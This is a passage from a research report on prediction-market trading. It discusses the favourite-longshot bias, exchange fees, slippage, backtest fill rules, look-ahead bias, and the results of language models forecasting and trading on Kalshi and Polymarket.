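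The result also did not carry over to a later model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to GPT-5.1 with news searches, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so applying the formula on the assumption that all models hedge can reduce accuracy.

GPT-5.1 did make another error that matters for longshots. Yuan and colleagues asked it separately about each outcome in sets where exactly one had to happen, so the probabilities in each set should have added up to 100%. Scaling all the forecasts down reduced the average squared error in these sums by a fifth, which implies that the sums tended to be too high. A model with this fault will overrate some candidates in an election, and may buy YES on several outsiders when at most one can win.

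Other tests found forecasts that were too extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gave five models 300 Kalshi questions with the settlement rules. Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated, gave 36 events a chance below 10%. Its average forecast for them was 5%, but 19% of them happened. It gave 20 events a chance of at least 90%, but only 70% of them happened. A trader who relied on these forecasts would have sold some longshots that were worth buying.

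Nel reports even greater overconfidence for GPT-5.2, but that figure is doubtful. The model gave only one event a chance below 50%, although 60% of the questions settled NO. It probably reported its confidence in its own answer instead of the chance of YES.

Confidence can also rise during research without any gain in accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks how an agent's forecasts change as it gathers evidence. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The same system did better on questions modelled on Polymarket, where its Brier score improved by about 0.03 and its confidence rose by only 1.6 points.

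Calibrated forecasts can look too cautious in a small sample. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compares four models' forecasts with betting odds on the tournament's 104 matches. The forecasts stayed close to the odds. Favourites with an implied chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%, so the models and the market both looked too cautious. Making the forecasts more extreme would have improved the scores, but perhaps only because this tournament had few upsets.

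The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore does not support a single correction for all language models. Even a reliable measure of a model's calibration would not show which side it buys, because that depends on the price. Suppose a contract has a 3% chance of paying out and costs 5 cents. A model that forecasts 4% is hedging toward 50%, but it still sells the longshot and makes money on average. If the price falls to 3.5 cents, the same forecast leads the model to buy, and it loses money on average.

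## How much of the profit is left after fees, spreads and thin order books?

Polymarket favourites return 0.83% on average. At that rate, a contract bought at 95 cents earns about 0.8 cents. The average comes from real purchases, so it already reflects the spread those buyers paid, but it leaves out fees, and later traders may have to pay more for the same contract.

### What the exchanges charge

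Kalshi charges takers a fee per contract of

0.07*q*(1 − *q*)

dollars, where *q* is the price in dollars. Kalshi filed this formula with its regulator in 2022, along with a statement that it charges nothing at settlement. The website River Markets lists the same rate for 2026, for every category of contract.

As a share of the price *q*, the fee is 0.07(1 − *q*), so it is highest for longshots, the cheapest contracts. The fee is 0.33 cents on both a 95-cent contract and a 5-cent contract, which is 0.35% of the first price and nearly 7% of the second. A trader who thinks a 5-cent YES is too expensive can buy NO at 95 cents and pay the lower percentage.

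Rounding can affect the fee on small orders more than the formula does. Under the 2022 rules, Kalshi rounded the fee on each trade up to the next cent, so a single 95-cent contract carried a fee of 1 cent, three times what the formula gives. The fee for a hundred of these contracts bought in one trade was 34 cents, or about a third of a cent each. Kalshi now adjusts for rounding when an order fills in several pieces, but it still keeps most customers' balances in whole cents. Fees per contract can therefore be much higher than the formula gives in an experiment that buys one contract at a time.

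Bürgi and colleagues note that makers on Kalshi paid no fees until after April 2025. According to the trade publication InGame, the first maker fee was a flat 0.25 cents per contract on selected markets, a quarter of the stake for a maker who bought at 1 cent. In July 2025 Kalshi replaced it with a fee that varies with the price, as the taker fee does. River Markets gives the maker rate as 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate, which comes to 0.08 cents per contract at a price of 95 cents. Kalshi's *Fees* states that only some markets charge maker fees, and only on orders that trade.

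Polymarket's fees are newer than Kalshi's. In January 2026 it charged takers a fee only in markets on 15-minute movements in cryptocurrency prices. It later extended the fee to most topics, using Kalshi's formula with different rates in place of 0.07, and changed those rates again on 20 November 2026. The table compares the rates before and after that change.

| Topic | Rate until 20 November 2026 | Rate since | Current fee at 95 cents |
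|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 cents |
| Other politics, except geopolitics | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 cents |
| Sports | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 cents |
| Finance and technology | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 cents |
| Economics, culture and weather | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 cents |
| Bitcoin over 5 or 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 cents |
| Other crypto | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 cents |
| Geopolitics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

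Polymarket charges makers no fees and gives some of them part of the fees that takers pay. Under the earlier rules in the *Maker Rebates Program*, makers in each market shared between 15% and 25% of its taker fees. Polymarket says that since November a maker has needed at least $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days to earn the standard rebate. Few research experiments involve that much trading. The rebate is also small, since 15% of the fee on a 95-cent election contract is less than 0.04 cents.

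Polymarket US, the company's separate exchange for American customers, has a different fee system. In April 2026, its *Trading Fee Schedule* set a taker fee of 0.10% of the amount paid for contracts and an equal rebate for makers. The fee is about 0.1 cents on a 95-cent contract, and the percentage is the same for longshots.

### The cost of one more cent

These fees take only part of the average profit on favourites, but paying 96 cents instead of 95 adds about 1% to the cost, which is more than the 0.83% gain on Polymarket.

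The table shows the average profit per contract for a taker who holds to settlement. The Polymarket column applies the 0.83% gain to a 95-cent contract with the current election fee. The Kalshi column uses the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to YES contracts, which gives a profit of 1.5 cents before fees on a 95-cent contract. In both columns, the contract's true chance of paying out stays the same as the buyer's price rises.

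| Purchase | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| At 95 cents, before fees | +0.8 cents | +1.5 cents |
| At 95 cents, after fees | +0.6 cents | +1.2 cents |
| At 96 cents, after fees | −0.4 cents | +0.2 cents |
| At 97 cents, after fees | −1.4 cents | −0.7 cents |

The Kalshi column may overstate gains in recent years. On the fitted line for early 2025, a YES contract at 95 cents gained only 0.1 cents, less than the fee, though a NO contract at the same price gained 1.7 cents.

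Costs matter less when the price is further from the true chance. Le estimated that political contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time. Kalshi's fee at that price is 1.3 cents, so a taker who paid an extra cent or two would still keep most of the 14-cent advantage. Fees and spreads are therefore a bigger problem for a rule of buying everything above 90 cents than for one that targets political contracts in the middle of the price range.

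An extra cent is a large part of a longshot's price. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and a model finds news that raises its chance of winning to 7%. The expected return is 40% before fees and 31% after Kalshi's fee. If the model pays 6 cents instead, the expected return after fees falls below 10%.

A trader who sells before settlement has to cross the spread again or wait for a buyer, and may owe a second fee. This makes it hard to profit from small mispricings without holding the contract until it settles.

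### Filling a $1,000 order

In the Kalshi inflation market of May 2025, only 105 YES contracts were on sale at the best price of 32 cents, with about 10,000 more at 33 cents. A trader with $1,000 to spend, leaving fees aside, would have bought as follows:

| Price | Contracts | Cost | Taker fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cents | 105 | $33.60 | $1.60 |
| 33 cents | 2,928 | $966.24 | $45.32 |
| Total | 3,033 | $999.84 | $46.92 |

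Slippage is $29.28, or 1 cent on each of the 2,928 contracts bought at the higher price. In the middle of the price range, the fee costs more than the slippage. Each contract costs 34.5 cents including the fee, so the trader can expect a profit only if the event's chance is above 34.5%. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer was 30 cents, so a trader who correctly put the chance at 33% would have been 3 points above the midpoint and still lost money on average.

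If the same quantities were on offer for a 95-cent favourite on Polymarket, 105 contracts would be available at 95 cents and the rest at 96. The first 105 would together cost about $100 and earn an average profit of about 58 cents after fees. Every contract after that would lose money on average, so a trader who knew the average error exactly would stop there.

Polymarket's order books also tend to offer little at the best price. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach measured how depth was distributed across the first ten price levels in 546 markets. The best level held a median of 13.7% of that depth, not much more than the 10% it would hold if depth were evenly distributed. In a tenth of the markets, it held 3.3% or less. A large order would usually have to be filled at several prices.

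### Waiting for a better price

A trader can avoid some of these costs by posting a bid instead of accepting an existing offer. On a favourite, where the advantage is about a cent, saving 1 cent could double the profit.

But the bid may never fill, and it is more likely to fill after bad news. Suppose a trader posts 100 bids at 94 cents, each for one contract on a different event. For 95 of the events, the contract is worth 98 cents. For the other five, bad news cuts its value to 50 cents before the trader can cancel. The 100 contracts are worth 95.6 cents on average, so buying at 94 cents appears to earn 1.6 cents per contract.

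If sellers accept only 38 of the 95 ordinary bids but all five of the others, the trader buys 43 contracts worth an average of 92.4 cents. The trader loses an average of 1.6 cents per contract, even though every bid was below the average value of all 100 contracts. Economists call this adverse selection, because better-informed people choose which offers to accept.

Bartlett and O'Hara describe a Kalshi contract from February 2026 on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity, and members bought NO. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents, and the contract settled NO. A maker whose 70-cent bid for YES was still open when the members traded would have lost the full 70 cents.

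In stock markets, a market maker can usually resell soon after an informed trade and lose only a few cents. Makers on Kalshi mostly hold to settlement, so a bad trade can cost them everything they paid. A spread of a few cents covers little of that loss, and standard theory predicts that makers will leave the markets where informed trading is most common.

Bartlett and O'Hara tested this by comparing contracts about a particular company or person with contracts about broad figures such as inflation or a share index. They found more informed trading in the first group. Yet makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in that group and 0.82 cents in the broad markets.

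The makers in the company and person markets gained 16.34 cents on an average win and lost 23.13 cents on an average loss, so they made money only because they won on 63.4% of contracts. They won that often because other traders bet too much on YES at mid-range prices as well as extreme ones, a broader error than the favourite-longshot bias.

In the company and person markets, one-sided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents predicted losses for makers. It did not predict losses in the broad markets, where a run of purchases may only follow the latest move in a share index, which can still reverse. A language model that leaves bids waiting while it works on other questions would struggle to react in time to news or a rush of orders.

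### Who gets the money

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted other traders' offers. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the winners' results.

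*Study* (Edelstein, 2026), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, says that 70.8% of users had lost money. Users who only posted offers were about 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than users who only accepted them. Switching to posted offers would not necessarily help a losing trader that much, because the two groups probably also differ in experience, software and choice of markets. Akey and colleagues found that traders' good months only modestly predicted later ones, and warn that even this may reflect which traders remained in the sample rather than skill.

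Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 paper *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* claims that traders profit from execution rather than information. According to LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution*, Della Vedova splits returns into a part that reflects whether the trader picked the winning side and a part that reflects the price paid relative to the contract's final value.

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises the study's main result, that traders who picked winners more often did not earn more because they tended to buy after the price had already moved. FatherSon's *Who Actually Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a less authoritative summary, reports that the study covered 222 million trades. It adds that retail traders lost money overall even when they were right more than half the time, while automated traders who were right about half the time made very large profits.

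How often a trader picks the winner is a weak measure of information, however. A trader who buys fairly priced contracts at 95 cents is right 95% of the time and earns nothing on average. Another trader might know that contracts priced at 20 cents have a 40% chance of paying out, buy them repeatedly, and double their money on average despite being wrong 60% of the time. Splitting profit between information and execution based on how often traders pick winners could credit the second trader's profit to execution, although it came entirely from information.

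The study is therefore better evidence that accuracy alone does not make money than that information does not matter, since buying early at a good price can require both accuracy and information. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic of buying favourites, where a buyer can be right about the direction in which a contract is mispriced and still lose money by paying a cent too much.

### A test with election forecasts

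If thin markets contain larger errors, a forecaster should find it easier to beat them but harder to invest much money in them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) provides a small test from the 2024 American elections. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with forecasts from three statistical models based mainly on polls, then calculated how much a trader would have earned by following each model. Each day, the trader bought one contract on the side to which the model gave a higher probability than the market did.

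The one clear success was FiveThirtyEight's model in contracts on 24 US House districts. Its Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.241 for Kalshi, and it was more accurate in 20 of the 24 districts. The imaginary trader earned 58 cents per dollar before fees. But Kalshi had opened these contracts only six days before the election, and trading in them totalled $236,000, an average of less than $10,000 per district.

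The results were very different in larger markets. The table shows returns per dollar, before fees, for a trader who relied on one of the two models that covered most contests.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | −92 cents | −100 cents |
| Presidential race by state | $48 million | −8 cents | −1 cent |
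| Senate races | $10 million | +5 cents | −7 cents |
| House districts | $236,000 | +58 cents | no forecast |

The loss in the national race is weak evidence because one election result decided all the bets. The models' estimates of Donald Trump's chances were generally lower than Kalshi's, so the trader bet against him day after day. The House returns also depend on a single election night, and Crane and Strumpf say the House sample is too small to separate the effect of a thin market from a bad week.

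The 58% return on the House contracts is enough to cover fees and an extra cent or two of slippage, but it applies to a bet of one contract a day. A trader who tried to put $100,000 into those markets would have accounted for a large part of the trading and moved prices towards the model's forecasts.

A result from the 2020 election is closer to the favourite-longshot bias. According to Crane and Strumpf, Crane and Vinson found that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts could have profited on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, only from near-certain contracts. PredictIt's fees and limits on each trader's stake kept the prices of those contracts below a dollar. The apparent profit therefore came from the exchange's rules, and the fees would have reduced what a real trader could collect.

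Crane and Strumpf also had records of Kalshi's 2024 election traders. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money and had the highest returns, while those with a single trade had the lowest. The most active group had put 64% of its money in the main contract on Trump, who won, so its high returns may have been partly luck.

### Why the bias has survived

Experienced traders make large profits, which makes it harder to explain why they have not removed the bias. Exchange rules are not the main obstacle. Bookmakers often restrict customers who keep winning, but Polymarket does not (Finance Magnates, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*).

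One cost is the interest a trader gives up on money left on the exchange. After the election fee, the average Polymarket favourite at 95 cents returns about 0.6%. A savings account that pays 4% a year would earn that much in 53 days, so a buyer who gets no interest would do better with the savings account if the contract has longer than that to run. *A quick survey of prediction market fees*, by whirligigbear, reports that Kalshi pays interest on a customer's whole balance, which removes much of this cost.

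For short contracts, waiting is a minor problem. Someone who earned 0.6% every ten days and reinvested it would gain over 20% in a year, if there were always another suitable contract with enough on offer. Bürgi and colleagues doubt there is enough for a professional investor. The median Kalshi contract in their data attracted $8,982 over its lifetime. Even in the busiest tenth of contracts, the average was only $526,245, and much less was available at any one moment. A large maker would have to offer better prices to attract other traders, and some orders would still go unfilled.

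Kalshi has grown substantially since that study's data ended in April 2025. River Markets puts Kalshi's trading at $39.7 billion in the year to February 2026, but about 87% of that was sports. On Polymarket, sports favourites lost slightly on average in the equally weighted data. If Kalshi's sports contracts are similar, most of the added depth is in markets with little or no bias to exploit.

Bürgi and colleagues give risk as their second explanation. Kalshi makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. At those figures, a trader would need about 640 unrelated contracts before the average gain was twice its standard error. For Polymarket favourites that return 0.6% after fees, the trader would need about 5,300.

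Finding that many unrelated contracts is difficult, since one election or one jump in the price of bitcoin can decide hundreds at once. Traders also can't easily insure against losses. Bartlett and O'Hara report that large share-trading firms, including Citadel Securities, stayed off Kalshi partly because they couldn't hedge their positions. Kalshi attributed about 5% of matched bids to big institutional makers and most of the rest to more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals.

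The third explanation is that traders did not know about the bias. Bürgi and colleagues note that many pricing errors in financial markets have shrunk after researchers published them. Ignorance is plausible for someone who buys an occasional longshot but less so for professional firms, because researchers have documented the same bias at racetracks since 1949. Susquehanna, the most prominent institutional market maker on Kalshi, already had experience in sports betting when it joined the exchange. If such firms know about the bias and leave part of it because the order books are too thin, publication alone will not remove it. A trader with a few hundred dollars could still profit from contracts that are too small for these firms, provided the orders fill at the right price.

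## What do simulated trades leave out?

Researchers often test trading strategies without spending money. In paper trading, a program follows a live market and records the trades it would have made. A backtest does the same with past data. Both need a fill rule, which determines how much of an order would have traded, if any, and at what price. When Zhang and colleagues ran both live and paper trading, the paper orders always filled, while live orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price. Favourites are mispriced by only about a cent, so the choice of fill rule can determine whether a strategy appears to make money.

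### One order under five rules

Suppose a trader wants 100 NO contracts on whether a minister will resign by Friday. NO last traded at 93 cents. The best bid is 91 cents, 40 contracts are on sale at 95 cents, and the other 60 are available at 97 cents. Each contract has a 96% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 96 cents. The table leaves out fees.

| Fill rule | Data needed | Price paid | Average profit |
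|---|---|---|---|
| Last traded price | Past trades | 93 cents | +$3.00 |
| Midpoint | Best bid and best offer | 93 cents | +$3.00 |
| Best offer, unlimited quantity | Best offer | 95 cents | +$1.00 |
| Walk through the order book | Quantity on offer at each price | 96.2 cents on average | −$0.20 |
| Wait in the queue at 91 cents | Order book, later trades and the orders ahead | 91 cents, if filled | −$0.67 |

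Past trades are the easiest data to get. Polymarket's trades are public, but its blockchain records do not include offers still waiting to be filled, as *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) explains. Testing a strategy against the order book therefore requires a recording of the book made at the time.

The last traded price is a sound basis for measuring what past traders earned, because somebody paid it. A backtest applies that price to a trade that nobody made, and in the example nobody is selling at 93 cents. The error can go either way, since a last trade at 97 cents would have made NO look too expensive. But a strategy buys contracts that look cheap, so it tends to select those whose last price is too low.

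The midpoint between 91 and 95 cents is also 93 cents. It is usually more current than the last trade, because makers can change their offers without trading. But a taker pays the offer, so the midpoint understates the cost of every purchase by half the spread, which is 2 cents here.

Pricing a simulated trade at the best offer is accurate for a small order, but it understates what the buyer would pay once the order exceeds the 40 contracts on sale at 95 cents. Gu and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they calculated returns as if no bet would move the price.

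A trader who buys 100 contracts from the order book pays $38.00 for the first 40 and $58.20 for the other 60, a total of $96.20 for contracts worth $96.00. Stopping after 40 would have earned 40 cents, so the result also depends on whether the trader checks the quantity on offer before buying.

This rule can still be too generous, because a seller may withdraw an offer before the order arrives. It can also be too strict for a patient trader, who might buy 40 contracts now and more later if another seller offers them at 95 cents.

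### Waiting in the queue

A trader could instead post a bid for 100 contracts at 91 cents. If the simulation assumes that the bid fills, the average profit is $5.00, more than under any rule in the table. But an exchange usually fills bids at the same price in the order they arrived, so the trader has to wait behind everyone already bidding 91 cents.

Suppose that nine times in ten there is no news and NO is worth 98 cents, and one time in ten bad news cuts its value to 78 cents. The average is still 96 cents. If the bid fills in a tenth of the cases without news and in all the cases with bad news, it fills 19% of the time, and the contracts it buys are worth 87.5 cents on average. Counting the attempts that buy nothing, the trader loses an average of 67 cents per attempt.

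DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, modelled this problem for financial markets. Suppose that in any second the price rises one step with probability *p* and falls one step with the same probability. A waiting bid always fills if the price falls, and otherwise fills with probability *r*. In a second when the bid fills, the average price change, in steps, is

−*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

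For futures on US Treasury bonds, DeLise estimated *p* at 1.73% and *r* at 1.8%, which gives an average fall of about half a step. With a one-step spread, waiting saves half a step compared with the midpoint, so the fall cancels nearly all that saving.

DeLise then compared backtest rules with a live simulator that tracked each order's place in the queue. Over one trading day, the simulator filled 1,985 orders. A rule that filled each order at the next matching trade produced 11,859 fills and by far the largest profit. Another rule, which filled orders at random intervals, produced only 1,134 fills but still showed much more profit than the simulator because it ignored the link between fills and falling prices.

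One rule filled every order that the price moved against, plus a small share of the others. Its profit came closest to the simulator's, but DeLise set that share using the same day's data, which made a close match easier.

Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, tested the same problem with real orders. In one week they posted 232,897 small orders in a bitcoin futures market, and 127,051 filled. The chance of a fill ranged from about 30%, when the queue on the order's own side was long and the opposite queue was short, to over 90% when the reverse was true. The orders most likely to fill also tended to do worse afterwards.

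Both studies used real orders because most order-book data gives only the total quantity at each price. If the total at 91 cents falls from 500 to 400 without a trade, somebody has cancelled an order, but the data does not show whether that order was ahead of the simulated one in the queue or behind it. Both studies used very busy markets, so they show how errors arise with waiting orders, but not how much those errors cost on Kalshi or Polymarket.

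### Thin markets and extreme prices

The first three rules give similar answers in a busy market, where the last trade may be seconds old and the spread only a cent. They can differ more in a thin market, where the last trade may be hours old, the spread several cents, and the quantity at the best price tiny. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), a study of how the wait for settlement affects prices, warns that midpoints may also be stale or come from wide spreads when trading is sparse and settlement is far away.

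Old prices are especially misleading when the trader is a language model that reads the news. Suppose NO last traded at 93 cents at nine o'clock. At noon the prime minister defends the minister, which makes NO worth 98 cents, and makers raise their offers to 98. If the backtest lets the model read the statement and then buy at 93 cents, the model appears to gain 5 cents from event information, even though the offers already reflected the news.

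The size of the price steps also matters at extreme prices. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested trading agents on Kalshi contracts priced in whole cents from 1 to 99. Suppose such a contract is worth 98.8 cents, with a bid of 98 and an offer of 99. A backtest that assumes a purchase at the midpoint of 98.5 shows a gain of 0.3 cents, but a real taker pays 99 and loses 0.2.

For longshots the percentages are much larger. If a YES contract has a bid of 1 cent and an offer of 3 cents and wins 2.5% of the time, a buyer at the midpoint gains 25% on average, while a buyer at the offer loses 17%.

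Mistakes about which waiting bids get filled matter more for strong favourites, since one loss on a contract bought at 95 cents cancels the profit from nineteen wins. A backtest that fills bids at random will include too few of these losses.

In *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, an account of its own forecasting model, the company Lightning Rod reports that most Polymarket questions have prices very close to zero or one, often because the event is effectively decided but the market has not closed. A simulation that can still buy the winning side at an old price of 98 cents would record a profit of 2 cents per contract, even if nobody was selling at that price.

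### Information from the future

A backtest can also use information that a trader could not have had at the time, an error called look-ahead bias. For example, choosing markets by their final trading volume introduces this bias, because volume often rises when something surprising happens.

Selecting markets by their final trading volume can make a losing bet look profitable. Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 5 cents and 30 of them pay out. Trading surges in those 30 and in another 170 where the event nearly happened. If the researcher keeps only these 200 busy markets, 15% of the contracts pay out, and buying YES at 5 cents appears to triple the stake. Across all 1,000 contracts, it would have lost 40%. Buying NO at 95 cents appears to lose 10.5% in the busy markets, but would have gained 2.1% across all 1,000. Lightning Rod avoided this problem by selecting questions on their volume and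 price at the time of the forecast.

A language model can also learn the outcome from its search results or its training data. Web pages change after publication, so a search for old articles may return newer text. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by replaying Polymarket questions against a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. The models could search only posts and comments written before the forecast date. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.234 to 0.179.

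Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. They kept markets with strong evidence in the archive, and the program that checked this looked for posts supporting the side that won. They also chose 106 questions that settled YES and 110 that settled NO, although 83% of the resolved markets in their pool had settled NO. This is reasonable for testing how models use evidence, but a trader could not have chosen markets that way. If someone backtested trades on these questions, buying every YES would probably look very profitable.

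An article's date is often not precise enough for a backtest. If a minister resigns at noon, a backtest that combines that day's news with the morning's price lets the model trade on the resignation before it happens. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study of US shares, therefore replays headlines by the minute of publication and checks every run for look-ahead. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that an article about an earlier period can also reveal the outcome if its author wrote with hindsight.

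Training data is harder to control than search results. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses language models to predict share returns from news, and compares models trained only on text up to a certain date with models trained on later text. For the main DatedGPT model, training on later text raised the simulated return by about a sixth, from 0.283% to 0.330%. Two other models also improved, but a fourth did not.

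### PolyBench

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) avoided several of these errors by recording Polymarket's order books alongside current news. It collected data on 38,666 markets between 6 and 12 February 2026, but fewer than half had an order book. The test used the 5,097 markets that had both an order book and news, and had settled by 21 February.

Seven language models received the settlement rules, the news and the order book for each market. A model could skip a market, or buy one side if its stated confidence was above 60%. It then staked $10 times that confidence ($8 at 80%). The simulation filled each order from the recorded offers, using up to five price levels, and held each contract to settlement.

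The last column is the Sharpe ratio, here the average return on a trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns.

| Model | Correct trades | Average confidence | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 86% | +17.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 86% | +6.2% | 0.01 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87% | −9.2% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 84% | −11.4% | −0.03 |
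| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86% | −12.1% | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 84% | −17.8% | −0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 81% | −25.2% | −0.22 |

The two profits could easily be luck. Each model made about 5,100 predictions. Even if every prediction had led to a trade and the events were unrelated, MiMo's average return would have been only about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and Gemini's about 0.7. The losses of the bottom three models are much harder to attribute to chance.

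Jumps in the return charts came from single trades that gained more than 1,000%. A gain that large requires a price below about 9 cents, so the model had assigned more than 60% confidence to an outcome priced as very unlikely. Buying such longshots is the opposite of exploiting the favourite-longshot bias. Gemini labelled 28.5% of its trades "stable yield", which suggests that they were in near-certain contracts. Those trades returned −0.1%.

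Cheng and colleagues also tried larger stakes. The two profitable models kept most of their returns at base stakes up to $100, but their returns fell sharply as the base stake approached $1,000. MiMo kept more of its returns than Gemini did until the base stake reached about $500.

PolyBench still assumes that every displayed offer was available when the order arrived. It also leaves out trading fees. This probably made little difference in early 2026, when Polymarket charged fees in few markets, but it would matter more today.

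Using settled markets may also distort the results. A contract on whether a minister will resign by June can settle in February if the minister resigns, but otherwise usually stays open until the deadline. A sample of contracts that settled early could therefore include too many successful longshots. Cheng and colleagues call the test contamination-proof, but newer models may have learned the outcomes in training. A fair test of those models would need new markets.

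### Replaying the order book

PolyBench takes one snapshot of each market. A replay instead gives the simulated trader a continuous record of the order book, so it can also simulate later trades and waiting orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) explains that the record is exact only until the simulated trader places an order. After that, real traders might have responded by raising their offers or cancelling their bids, and the record doesn't include those reactions.

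PredictionMarketBench replays four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering the price of bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two American football games. Waiting orders join the queue behind the quantity already displayed and fill according to the recorded trades. The simulation charges both maker and taker fees. It does not model the delay before an order reaches the exchange, and it leaves out some details of Kalshi's queue rules.

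Arora and Malpani gave each trader $1,000 for each of four events and let it act every five minutes. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, lost $110.62 in total, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. But the random program bought far fewer contracts, and it lost more per contract (6.2 cents, compared with 5.3 cents for the language model). A standard rule that buys after unusually large price falls made $66.68, of which $64.10 came from the bitcoin event. The test covered too few events to rank the strategies.

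*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) reports a much larger test with two fill rules. The language model Qwen3.8-27B turned written trading ideas into programs, which traded on Polymarket data from June to September 2026.

One simulator estimated the bid and offer from recent trade prices, assumed that contracts would be available at about the recent rate of trading, and charged no fees. It filled 96% to 98% of orders, and the programs gained 0.6% to 0.8% on average. The other replayed the order book with delays, limited depth and an estimated place in the queue. It filled about 26% of orders, and the programs lost about 3.5%.

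That difference cannot be attributed to the fill rules alone, because the simulators tested different sets of programs and ran them for different lengths of time. The order-book replay used two-hour periods, while the other simulator allowed up to 48 hours. Both selected markets partly by how much trading data existed for the period under test, which a live trader could not have known in advance. When calculating returns, both also left out runs in which no order filled.

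## What have language models earned by trading?

Language models have mostly lost money when trading with real funds. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi in early 2026, and all six lost at least 16%. In a much smaller trial, Gu and colleagues let one model trade with $200, and it finished with $360.67.

Simulated trading has produced both profits and losses. The seven PolyBench models had returns between −25% and +18%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) calculated a profit of about 12% for a model they had trained on Polymarket questions. Tao and colleagues calculated losses for four newer models.

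| Study | Period | Money | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | By May 2025 | Simulated, one contract per question | 1,265 | +12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | January to March 2026 | Real, $10,000 for each of six models | 2,916 | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | February to March 2026 | Real, same six models | 481 | 0% to −2.7% |
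| Gu and colleagues, Kalshi | April and May 2026 | Real, $200 for one model | 236 | +80% |
| Tao and colleagues, both exchanges | September 2026 | Simulated, $1 a trade for each of four models | 947 | −3.7% to −5.7% if held to settlement |

### Simulated trading in 2025

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a continuing test in which models forecast events listed on prediction markets. It adds 20 events a day. Before forecasting, every model receives the latest prices and trading volumes, along with the same news, which GPT-4o finds by searching the web. The 2025 results cover 1,367 events with 72,136 contracts.

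Prophet Arena converts language models' forecasts into simulated bets. Yang and colleagues describe the results as "promising market returns". But Gu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, wrote in 2026 that every agent on its leaderboard had lost money, although several had forecast more accurately than the market. Both could be correct, because the leaderboard changes over time and returns depend on the betting rule.

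Prophet Arena's events had an average of 53 contracts each. When only one contract in an event can win, nearly all of them must be longshots, so the return on a bet spread across all the contracts depends heavily on how the model treats small probabilities.

A more accurate model can earn less from trading. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether the next day's market would rise, fall or stay roughly flat. In simulated bitcoin trading, the trained model made more accurate predictions than the untrained one but earned a lower return. The simulation had no binary contracts, and so no favourites or longshots.

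Jang and colleagues blame the training reward, which was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how far the price moved. A trader who gains 1% on nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right 90% of the time and still loses money.

Turtel and colleagues used a reward better suited to prediction markets, based on each forecast's Brier score. They trained a fairly small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt contained a question and news headlines from before the forecast date. Their description of the prompt does not mention the market price, so the model apparently forecast without seeing it.

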